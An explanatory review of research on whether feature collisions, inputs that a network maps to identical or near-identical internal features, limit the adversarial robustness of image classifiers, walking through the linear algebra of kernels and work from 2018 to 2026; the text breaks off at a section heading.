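# Do colliding features limit the adversarial robustness of deep networks?

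## What a feature collision is and what robustness means

An image classifier takes the numbers stored in a picture and returns a label, such as "ostrich". Since 2012 most of the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long sequences of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. A network's features, or activations, are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its label. A feature collision occurs when two different pictures produce exactly the same features. Adversarial robustness concerns whether a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture can change its label, which looks like the reverse problem.

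Some researchers argue that feature collisions make networks more vulnerable to attack. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, by Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, makes this argument most directly. Scientific Reports published it in February 2026, and an earlier version had been available as a preprint since May 2022. Judging the argument requires a little linear algebra and some terms from the study of attacks.

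### A network as a chain of layers

Ozbulak and colleagues write a network as a composition of functions. The input x is a list of numbers. The first layer, f₁, turns it into a new list, the second layer works on that list, and so on up to the last layer, whose output has one number for each class:

g(x) = fₜ( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … )

The final numbers are the logits, and the largest one determines the predicted class. In the simplest networks, layers with trainable weights alternate with activation functions, which are fixed nonlinear rules applied to each number separately. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

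A collision occurs at layer k when two distinct inputs have identical activations after k layers. After training, each later layer is a deterministic function of only the previous layer's output, so it also returns the same result for both inputs. The network therefore gives both inputs the same logits, and so the same label and confidence.

Sharing a label is a much weaker condition than colliding. A network should label a thousand different pictures of ostriches "ostrich", but it will normally produce different logits for each. For two pictures to collide, everything that passes on to later layers must be equal. Many networks have shortcut connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so two pictures can have the same features inside one branch and still differ in the sum. In the standard image networks, nothing bypasses the first weight layer, so equal outputs from that layer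 are enough for a collision.

Mathematicians call a function injective if it has no collisions at all.

### Rank, kernel and nullity

A weight layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and usually adds a constant vector. The constant shifts every input's result by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which inputs collide. If W has m rows and n columns, it turns n numbers into m weighted sums of those numbers. Multiplication by W is linear, so W(x + v) = Wx + Wv.

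The matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) maps (a, b, c) to (a, b), dropping the third number. The inputs (2, 5, 1) and (2, 5, 9) both become (2, 5), so later layers compute the same output for both. Their difference is (0, 0, 8), which the matrix sends to zero. For any matrix W, two inputs collide exactly when W sends their difference to zero. The set of all vectors that W sends to zero is called its kernel, or null space, and it determines every collision that W can cause.

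In the example, the kernel is the line of all multiples of (0, 0, 1), so its dimension, called the nullity, is 1. The rank is the dimension of the set of outputs the matrix can produce. Here it is 2, because every pair of numbers is reachable. Rank and nullity always add up to the number of inputs (the rank-nullity theorem), here 2 + 1 = 3. Since the rank cannot exceed the number of outputs, a matrix with n inputs and m < n outputs has a nullity of at least n − m. This minimum depends only on the matrix's shape, so training cannot lower it. Ozbulak and colleagues base the theorem they call the inevitability of colliding features on this minimum.

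The toy matrix has a kernel because it ignores one coordinate, but a trained matrix can have a kernel without ignoring any. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) turns (a, b, c) into (a + b, c). Every coordinate affects the output, but the kernel contains (1, −1, 0), so raising the first coordinate and lowering the second by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. In an image, such a direction is a pattern of colour shifts across neighbouring pixels that together leave the output unchanged, although changing any one of those pixels alone would affect it.

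The nullity forced by a matrix's shape is only a minimum. If a matrix has rows (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), its second output is always twice the first, so its rank is 1 and its nullity is 2, although its shape forces a nullity of only 1. A square matrix has no forced nullity, but it can still have a nonzero kernel if some of its rows are redundant. We have to measure how much of a real network's nullity comes from its shape and how much from its trained values.

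In an approximate collision, a map sends different inputs to nearly the same output. Adding a third row, (0, 0, 0.001), to the first matrix reduces the nullity to zero and makes the map injective, but (2, 5, 1) and (2, 5, 9) now map to (2, 5, 0.001) and (2, 5, 0.009). Inputs that were 8 apart end up 0.008 apart. This constrains the rest of the network less than an exact collision, where the difference is lost for good, because a later layer could still recover the difference by multiplying the third number by a thousand.

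### Windows and patches

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Convolutional networks apply a small matrix repeatedly to parts of the picture instead of multiplying all these numbers by one enormous matrix. In the ResNet family of classifiers, the first layer works on windows of 7 by 7 pixels, moves two pixels at a time, and pads the picture with a border three pixels wide, as Ozbulak and colleagues note in their supplementary material. The layer uses the same matrix to turn each window's 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers into 64 outputs.

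A matrix that turns 147 numbers into 64 must have a kernel, but this does not prove that the whole layer has one, because the windows overlap. Neighbouring windows share five of their seven columns, and a pixel away from the border lies in nine to sixteen windows. A change that the matrix maps to zero in one window also alters the overlapping windows, and the matrix must map it to zero there too. Whether such changes exist for an entire picture needs a separate argument.

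Vision transformers avoid this complication. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that divides the picture into a grid of non-overlapping square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each patch flattens into 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one shared matrix maps every patch to a vector of fixed length. The length is 768 in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large, so the matrix's shape doesn't force a kernel in either version. If the trained matrix has one anyway, a kernel vector can be added to a single patch without changing the others, and a 224-by-224 picture has 196 patches to choose from. The model then adds a vector that encodes each patch's position, but that vector is the same for both pictures, so they still collide.

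### Adversarial examples and how to count them

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label a network gave it, and found changes that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration, they altered a varied set of pictures so that the image classifier AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as small but intentionally worst-case, and add that the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

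We write the change as δ, with one entry for each number in the picture, and measure how small it is with a norm. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For δ = (3, −4), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. The attacker can use any δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

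The usual budgets appear in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, they are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Colour values here run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to eight steps.

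The two norms allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255, the ℓ∞ budget, produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little unless it specifies a norm and an ε.

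Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each picture within the budget. The measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods, and a stronger attack could only lower them.

Across the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget, Bunzel finds that clean accuracy averages 87.49% and robust accuracy 53.44%. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so attacks turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 18% of test images. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. If collisions limit robustness, they should help explain such losses.

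All 186 of Bunzel's defended models owe their robustness to adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, as two nested problems. Let the loss L measure how wrong the network's output is for a picture x with true label y, and let θ stand for the weights. Training then seeks

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

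The inner problem is an attack. Starting from a training picture, the algorithm repeatedly moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the result back whenever it leaves the budget. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered pictures, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The objective rewards keeping the same label within a small neighbourhood of each training picture, but it doesn't directly penalise keeping that label far outside the neighbourhood, where the picture may have turned into something else.

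### Why the connection is not obvious

A network is too sensitive when a tiny change to a picture changes its label, as in an adversarial example, and not sensitive enough when features collide. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019), which Ozbulak and colleagues take as their starting point, presents collisions as the opposite of what work on adversarial examples had shown. It is not obvious why collisions should make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, since insensitivity seems to be what a defender wants.

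If a network returns the same logits for every image, all its inputs collide and no attack can change its label. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. The network is useless because it cannot separate the classes, not because it is vulnerable to attacks.

The matrix that drops the third coordinate is a less crude example of the same point. Suppose that (2, 5, 1) belongs to one class and (2, 5, 9) to another. Every classifier that works on the output of this matrix gets at least one of them wrong. Now suppose that the classes differ in the first coordinate and that the third records only the brightness of the background. The collision then does no harm. It even helps, because an attacker cannot affect the classifier by changing the brightness. The matrix, its kernel and its nullity are the same in both cases, but the kernel lies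 differently relative to the classes, and the nullity does not measure that.

Ozbulak and colleagues also conclude that the adversarial risk is worse than researchers had thought, because an attacker with one adversarial example can add kernel vectors to it and obtain unlimited others with exactly the same output. They are right about the number of adversarial examples. But robust accuracy counts a test picture as a failure once a single attack within the budget succeeds, so further successes on that picture don't change the figure. Collisions would lower robust accuracy only if they made the first success possible.

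For a given feature extractor (the layers of a network up to some chosen point), norm and budget ε, do the extractor's collisions, exact or approximate, put an upper bound on the robust accuracy of every classifier that could be built on it? If so, is that bound low enough to explain the errors that attacks find in real networks? A looser, related question is whether networks with larger kernels tend to be easier to attack.

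The answer is easiest to follow in roughly the order in which researchers worked it out. Experiments between 2018 and 2020 showed that networks can keep their answer when a picture changes greatly, sometimes even when its true class changes. In 2022 the argument moved from activation functions to weights, which raises the questions of how large the kernels of popular architectures are and whether they remain when windows overlap. A result from 2023 gives the condition under which a collision makes an error unavoidable, and work from 2024 to 2026 traces fragility to features that a network has compressed. The report then covers adversarially trained models, which also have kernels, and the consequences for defences.

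## 2018–2020: networks are found to ignore large changes

Two groups did most of this early work, between November 2018 and February 2020. Li, Zhang and Malik studied the features inside the network and traced the effect to the ReLU activation function. A second group, centred on Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Jens Behrmann, compared networks with human judgement and looked for changes that alter what a picture shows but not the network's answer.

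### How ReLU makes inputs collide

A unit is one output of a layer, and its pre-activation is the weighted sum it computes before ReLU. ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, so −2 and −50 have the same effect on the rest of the network. Li and colleagues built their argument on this. A unit is active if the target picture gives it a positive pre-activation, and inactive otherwise. Another picture collides with the target at a layer exactly when it gives every active unit in that layer the same pre-activation as the target does and keeps every inactive unit at or below zero.

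Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two units that compute a + b and a − b, with no constants added. The target (1, 3) gives pre-activations of 4 and −2, which ReLU turns into 4 and 0. An input collides with the target if a + b = 4 and a − b ≤ 0. The points that satisfy both conditions form a half-line that starts at (2, 2) and runs through (1, 3), (0, 4) and (−10, 14). ReLU causes all of these collisions, because the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has rank 2 and therefore zero nullity, so it causes none by itself.

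How many inputs collide with a target depends on how many units the target activates. The input (3, 1) gives 4 and 2, both positive. Since a + b = 4 and a − b = 2 have only one solution, no other input collides with it. The input (−3, 1) gives −2 and −4, both negative, so both units output zero, as they do for every input in a quarter of the plane.

Li and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. Suppose the layer has d inputs and the target activates N₊ of its units, with N₊ smaller than d. The colliding inputs then form a convex polytope in a flat subspace of at least d − N₊ dimensions. A convex polytope is a region with flat faces that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and it may extend to infinity. In the proof, each active unit contributes an equation, and N₊ equations remove at most N₊ dimensions. Each inactive unit contributes an inequality,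 which only cuts off one side of the remaining space. If the target's inactive units are all strictly below zero, the input can move slightly in any remaining direction without activating them, so infinitely many inputs collide.

In the paper's published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, two of the three reviewers wondered whether the constraints could contradict one another and leave no region. The constraints can't contradict one another, because the target satisfies all of them.

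Li and colleagues also argue that because these polytopes come from the activation function and not from the weights, retraining can change their volume but cannot in general remove them. This claim is too strong, because the proposition requires N₊ to be smaller than d, and the weights help determine which units are active. A layer with many more units than inputs may activate d or more of them for a given picture, and that picture may then collide with nothing, like (3, 1) above.

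The condition does hold comfortably in the first network tested, whose first layer turns 784 pixel values into 256 units. Even if a picture activated all 256, the colliding inputs would fill at least 528 dimensions because of the matrix's shape alone, and ReLU would contribute nothing. The 2022 argument from weights starts from this kind of layer.

### Searching for colliding pictures

To find such regions in trained networks, Li and colleagues looked for their corners. Because the region is convex, any weighted average of several corners also collides with the target. For each corner they pick one inactive unit, i, and search for the picture u that minimises

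(α/2) Σⱼ (ỹⱼ(u) − yⱼ)² + β [ ỹᵢ(u) + Σₖ |ỹₖ(u)| ]

Here ỹ(u) is the vector of pre-activations that u produces, j runs over the target's active units, yⱼ is the target's value for unit j, and k runs over the inactive units other than i. The constants α and β balance the two parts. The first part keeps the active units at the target's values. The second part pushes unit i as far below zero as possible and keeps the other inactive units close to zero. In the two-unit example, if inputs must lie between 0 and 4, the colliding set is the segment from (2, 2) to (0, 4), and pushing the second unit down leads to the corner (0, 4). In a larger layer, a different choice of i usually leads to a different corner.

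The proposition describes exact collisions, but this search finds approximate ones. A reviewer doubted that the minimum always falls on a corner, and the paper describes the resulting activations as similar, not identical. The search has the advantage of working directly on pictures, because at a deep layer the polytope is a region of the previous layer's activations, and there may be no picture that produces a given point in it.

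The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network with two hidden layers that classified 96.64% of the test images correctly. The target was an image of a 7. Li and colleagues found one set of five corners at the first hidden layer by searching from the target, and a second set of five by searching from a different image. They drew 2,000 random averages of the corners in each set, and the network labelled all of them as 7 with a confidence of 1.0.

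In the first set, the corners are harder to read but still recognisable as 7s, and Li and colleagues object to the undiminished confidence, not the label. In the second set, the corners are clearly not 7s, so the label is wrong too.

The corners within each set lie about 1.3 apart in ℓ2 distance, which Li and colleagues call quite large. An average pair of MNIST pictures lies 10.21 apart, about eight times as far. The 1.3 is also only the distance between colliding pictures, not their distance from the target or from the picture where the search began. Five corners span at most four dimensions, so the 2,000 samples come from a small part of a region that has at least 528.

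For ImageNet they used VGG-16, a convolutional network whose five best guesses include the right class for 92.7% of pictures. They looked for collisions at fc6, its first fully connected layer. The network again assigned the target's class to all 2,000 samples from each polytope, with an average confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. The distance between corners was 12 to 24% of the average distance between ImageNet pictures.

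The corners of one polytope look much alike to a person because they differ mainly in fine detail. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the search in a way that forced coarser changes. They cut 37 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels from a tenth of ImageNet's pictures, and changed a picture only by blending similar patches at each position. Starting from a picture of a church, they found one set of corners that collides with that picture and another that collides with a picture of a cleaver. The network assigned all the samples to the target's class, but with less confidence than before. These collisions are rather loose, since the network's confidence was 0.999 for the cleaver picture and 0.800 for the samples that were supposed to match it.

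One reviewer doubted that the colliding pictures differed enough from their targets for the collisions to matter. Even in the patch version, the reviewer could see traces of the target in the corners, and giving a picture a cleaver's features is less obviously a mistake if the picture contains traces of a cleaver. In a footnote to the published paper, Li and colleagues take the opposite view, that a person can clearly tell a colliding picture from its target. Neither side tested the pictures on a panel of people, so both relied on their own impressions. Li and colleagues also suggested possible uses in their reply to the reviewers. A large polytope around a training picture might reveal a region with too little training data, and a training method might penalise the size of the polytopes. The reviewer thought this reasonable, "if a bit optimistic".

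Earlier work gave some reason to expect such traces, since researchers who tried to reconstruct a picture from its features had often ended up with something resembling the original. Li and colleagues conjecture that those searches stopped too early. A loss that compares only the values after ReLU becomes flat as soon as the picture enters the polytope, so the search stops near the edge, where the picture may still look like the target. The loss used by Li and colleagues keeps pushing the inactive units after that point.

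These experiments don't measure robust accuracy, because nothing limits how far the search may move from its starting picture. If a small change to a picture of a 3 gave it the features of a 7, the result would be an ordinary adversarial example caused by a collision. Li and colleagues mention that Shafahi and colleagues used the term "feature collision" in 2018 for a similar case, an input that is near one picture in feature space and near a picture of another class in pixel space. Li and colleagues' definition drops the pixel-space requirement.

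### An invertible network with the same failure

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), by Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge, predates the work on ReLU and takes the true class into account. It compares a network with an oracle, an ideal labeller who knows the true class of every picture. In practice, people serve as the oracle. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the oracle's label changes but the network's output stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

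To find out what information a network ignores in its decision, Jacobsen and his co-authors built a fully invertible version of a design called RevNet. One can run every layer backwards, so no two pictures collide at any layer. The last layer contains as many numbers as the picture and determines it completely. The label, however, depends only on the logits, which are a few of these final numbers, one for each class. The readout ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a thousand classes, there would be 1,000 logits and 149,528 nuisance variables.

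With such a network, one can construct exact collisions at the readout without any search, by combining the logits of picture A with the nuisance variables of picture B and running the network backwards. The resulting picture has exactly A's logits, and so A's label and confidence, but it looks like B. Almost everything a person would use to recognise the object is in the nuisance variables, which the readout ignores. The paper reports the same excessive invariance in an ordinary ResNet.

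Even a perfect classifier's logits would collide, because no continuous function can map 150,528 numbers to 1,000 without collisions. This network's failure is that it gives pictures of different objects the same logits, which a perfect classifier would never do. The experiment is also evidence against removing kernels from the layers as a remedy. None of this network's layers had a kernel, and it still failed, because the readout used too little of the information the layers had preserved.

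*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* attributes the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Cross-entropy rewards logits that predict the label, regardless of how much other information about the class remains elsewhere. If one cue is enough to separate the training images, the loss does little to make the network use a second. The paper proposes replacing it with independence cross-entropy, which adds a second classifier that learns to predict the class from the nuisance variables, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the class into the logits. After this training on MNIST, combining the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another produced a digit of the class given by the logits, and the nuisance variables mostly changed the handwriting style. The method relies on the network being invertible.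 In an ordinary network, some of the discarded information no longer exists at the last layer, so a second classifier cannot detect it there.

### Robust models that keep the wrong answer

This earlier work puts no limit on the size of the change. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied changes of limited size and considered whether defences against ordinary attacks might make a network too invariant.

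One of their examples is a digit classifier that first thresholds the picture, turning every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Small changes rarely move a pixel across the threshold, so the classifier is very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But if someone draws the extra strokes of a 4 in a grey just below 0.5, thresholding deletes them and leaves the same picture as a 1. Thresholding causes both the robustness and the error, because it maps many different pictures to the same features.

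Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made this into a general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They count an invariance-based adversarial example only if the change stays within ε. Without this limit, the attack is trivial, because an attacker can replace an 8 with any other digit that the network already mistakes for an 8.

They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture lies closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, and they argue that the usual norms are far from aligned. In one of their examples, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves it a goldfinch. A classifier that keeps its answer under every change of that length gets the pineapple wrong, and one that changes its answer every time gets the noisy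 goldfinch wrong. Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task, because a program with such a distance and one labelled picture per class could classify everything perfectly by choosing the class of the nearest labelled picture.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem with a single budget. Suppose each picture is one number, the true class is A below 3 and B from 3 upwards, and the data contain only 1 (an A) and 9 (a B). With a budget of 3.5, a model that switches from A to B at 5 gives the expected label everywhere within 3.5 of both examples, so its robust accuracy is 100%. But it is wrong between 3 and 5, and an attacker can reach 3 from 1 with a change of only 2. The true classifier, which switches at 3, has a robust accuracy of 50%. It correctly answers B between 3 and 4.5, but this counts as a failure because the test is based on the assumption that everything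 within 3.5 of an A is also an A.

A budget just under 2 no longer penalizes the true classifier, but it allows a model to switch labels anywhere between 3 and 7. A model that switches at 6 also scores 100%, and it mislabels a 9 that an attacker has moved down to 5.

Both models' errors go undetected because the data contain nothing between 1 and 9. Tramèr and colleagues think something similar happens in real datasets. Excessive robustness can carry over to new test images only if the data contain what they call an overly robust feature, one that predicts the label and survives large changes but doesn't define the class. In their made-up example, the first coordinate is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the class. The second coordinate is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in the curated training data it matches the class, say, 99% of the time.

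A classifier that uses only the second coordinate then has a robust accuracy of about 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, since no change that small can flip the sign of a coordinate with magnitude 1. An attacker who changes the first coordinate by slightly more than 0.5 flips the true class without changing the classifier's output. In linear algebra terms, the classifier's kernel contains the only direction that determines the true class. As a real example, they suggest the number of bright pixels in an MNIST digit, which should have little to do with whether the digit is an 8 but predicts it fairly well in that dataset.

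They tested real defences on MNIST, because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. Their algorithm slightly rotates, shifts and resizes training digits of other classes to find one close to a given test digit. It then moves the test digit towards that neighbour within the budget. It never uses the network under attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

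The algorithm changed the label humans gave to 21 of 100 digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and to 37 at 0.4. The hand-made changes succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the algorithm's success rate at 0.4 is far below what that budget allows. In a variant that limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, the algorithm succeeded on 55 digits, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

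The table gives two measurements for each model. Robust accuracy counts a digit's original label as correct. Agreement is the share of successfully altered digits for which the model chose the same new label as people did. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences by Schott and colleagues, and Binary-ABS thresholds its input.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
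|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The adversarially trained model has the best robust accuracy at 0.3, but it agreed with people on none of the altered digits. Binary-ABS did no better. The undefended network, which an ordinary attack defeats every time, agreed with people most often, although even it missed two out of three changes at the smaller budget. The percentages are based on only a few dozen pictures for most budgets, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between the undefended network and the two most robust ones is too large to be explained by the small sample.

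The pattern also held when Tramèr and colleagues varied only the training budget, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the model agreed with people. This side effect extends to larger changes than the protection does. A model trained at 0.2 withstands only 6% of ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it does worse than an undefended network on invariance-based examples of that size.

A certified defence from Zhang and colleagues did no better. It came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 would alter the model's correct answer. On the 100 pictures the algorithm had made at that budget, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, in line with the guarantee, but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made pictures, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees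 only that the answer stays the same, and at a budget of 0.4 that answer is often wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to repair this by also training on rotated and shifted digits, which makes it harder for a model to rely on overly robust features. Those models agreed with people more often, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than the undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports more success from training on both kinds of adversarial example. Training on both at the same time made a convolutional network relatively robust to both, and worked better than training on one kind after the other. The researchers used labels from people because they found that the earlier algorithm was often wrong about whether the digit had really changed.

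*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) offers a partial explanation for why small perturbations during training have such wide effects. Adversarial training moves the training images very slightly, which can be enough to hide a useful feature from the network completely. The network then becomes invariant to that feature over a much larger distance. On CIFAR-10, the effect was strongest for fine, high-frequency patterns. Moving only a handful of training images could produce it locally.

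The MNIST budgets are much larger than those for other datasets. A budget of 0.3 is about 76/255, while the usual one for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 and for ImageNet 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain on ImageNet. These changes are three to four times the usual budgets, so it's unlikely that many of the errors in standard robustness tests are correct answers to pictures whose true class has changed. The modest robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models therefore needs some other explanation.

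These experiments also don't establish anything about feature collisions in robust networks, because they compare labels, and two pictures can share a label without sharing features. Tramèr and colleagues make this point themselves and cite work by Engstrom and colleagues that found the opposite tendency inside the network. Pictures of different classes with nearly the same logits were hard to find in adversarially trained models but easy to find in ordinary ones.

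### When a collision does harm

A collision between two pictures of the same true class is harmless. Robustness even requires something like it, because a robust classifier must give a picture the same label under every allowed change. The features may vary under these changes as long as the same logit stays the largest, but if they don't vary at all, the label can't change.

If two pictures of different classes collide, the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. This need not lower robust accuracy, which counts only errors that an attacker can reach from a test picture, so a collision far from every test picture has no effect on it. The collision does lower robust accuracy when the attacker can reach one of the pair from a test picture of the first class and the other from a test picture of the second, both within the budget. Later work, in 2023, made this condition exact.

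Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a linear classifier's resistance to ordinary attacks depends on the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change. Collisions depend on the kernel, which can vary independently of the largest singular value, so the size of the kernel doesn't determine resistance to ordinary attacks. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has the same kernel as the one with rows (100, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but the second turns a change of 0.01 in the first coordinate into a change of 1.

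They also studied a synthetic task in which a single kernel has both harmless and harmful effects. The inputs have 500 coordinates and lie on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It compares the point's length with a threshold, but ignores ten of the coordinates when computing the length. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points, because those ten coordinates typically account for only 2% of the squared length.

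If an attacker changes the ten ignored coordinates but keeps their combined length the same, the point stays on its sphere and the collision is harmless. If the attacker increases that length instead, a typical point on the inner sphere reaches the outer one after a change of about 0.70. The classifier then wrongly places it on the inner sphere.

An ordinary attack works on points on the outer sphere. The attacker shifts some of a point's length into the ignored coordinates, keeping the point on the outer sphere, until the length that the classifier measures falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.14, about midway between the lengths it measures for the two classes, this takes a change of about 0.46 for a typical point. A classifier that used all 500 coordinates would never make this mistake, so the kernel appears to be the cause.

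However, most of the weakness at that distance comes from the threshold. No point on the inner sphere has a measured length above 1, so the threshold could drop to 1 without causing new errors on that sphere. The attacker would then need a change of about 0.71, which is the smallest change that makes points on the outer sphere collide with points on the inner one. For changes of that size or larger, hardly any choice of threshold helps.

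## 2022: the argument moves from activations to weights

Li and colleagues had traced collisions to ReLU, which many newer networks don't use. Ozbulak and colleagues looked for collisions in the weights, because every network has them. *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* came out as a preprint in 2022, and the 2026 journal version keeps its central theorem in a narrower form. If the first weight matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, every input collides with infinitely many others, whatever activation function follows.

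### The theorem, step by step

Let the first layer compute Wx + b, where W has m rows and n columns, and m is smaller than n.

1. The rank of W is at most m, so its nullity is at least n − m, which is at least 1.
2. The kernel therefore contains a vector φ that is not zero, and Wφ = 0.
3. For any input x and any number β, W(x + βφ) + b = Wx + βWφ + b = Wx + b.
4. The rest of the network receives the same numbers for x and x + βφ, so it returns the same output.

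The activation function appears only in the last step, where any function works because equal inputs give equal outputs. The set of colliding inputs is also simpler than in the ReLU argument, where it depends on the image and ends where an inactive unit would switch on. Here the set contains an infinite straight line through x, with the same direction for every x.

Ozbulak and colleagues state the condition in terms of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. (The paper writes this product as WWᵀ because its matrices have one row per input.) The smallest eigenvalue equals the smallest value of ‖Wv‖² among all vectors v of length 1, so it is zero exactly when W has a nonzero kernel. If it is small but positive, W shrinks some direction strongly, and inputs far apart in that direction approximately collide. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1,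 0) and (0, 0, 0.001) has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.000001.

For convolutional layers, the paper applies the same steps to a table in which each row is one window of the image, and adds φ to each row. This leaves out the overlap between windows, which the next section covers.

### Why only the first matrix counts

Lemma 3 of the preprint makes a stronger claim, that a network has collisions if any of its weight matrices, at any depth, has fewer outputs than inputs. The proof uses a vector φ in the kernel of layer k's weight matrix, so the activations v and v + φ give the same result. It concludes that two inputs to the network collide, but does not show that any input produces v + φ.

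A two-layer network shows that this can fail. The first layer turns (a, b) into (a, b, a + b), and the second drops the third number. The second matrix has three inputs, two outputs and a nullity of 1, so Lemma 3 implies collisions. But the network returns its input (a, b) unchanged, so no two inputs collide. The kernel of the second matrix consists of the multiples of (0, 0, 1). Adding a nonzero multiple to (a, b, a + b) gives a vector whose third number is not the sum of the first two, and the first layer never produces such a vector. Inputs still don't collide if an injective activation function such as tanh is placed between the layers.

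In the journal version, Ozbulak and colleagues limit the theorem to the first weight matrix, where the problem cannot arise because any list of numbers may serve as input. For a later layer k they add a condition. Some input x′ must satisfy

f₍ₖ₋₁₎(x′) = f₍ₖ₋₁₎(x) + βφ

for some β other than zero, where f₍ₖ₋₁₎ stands for all the layers before k taken together. Finding x′ means solving a system of nonlinear equations, which may have no solution. They note one case in which a solution must exist: if the activations of x lie in the interior of the set that the earlier layers can produce, a small enough step along φ stays inside that set. In the two-layer example the first layer produces only a plane in three-dimensional space, and a plane has no interior. The condition also fails for many pictures in ReLU networks. ReLU never returns a negative number, so a picture that leaves even one unit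 inactive lies on the edge of the set of possible activations. A collision may still exist there, but this argument doesn't supply it.

The tone changed along with the theorem. The preprint called collisions "inevitable" in popular networks, and the journal version calls them highly likely.

For two linear layers, the layers' shapes force a collision exactly when the network has more inputs than outputs. Suppose an injective first layer maps n inputs to d numbers, and a second maps those to m outputs, with m smaller than d. The first layer's outputs fill an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, and the second layer's kernel has at least d − m dimensions. Two subspaces must share a line if their dimensions add up to more than d. Here that happens when n + (d − m) > d, which simplifies to n > m, so the width d of the middle layer doesn't matter.

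### No continuous classifier avoids collisions

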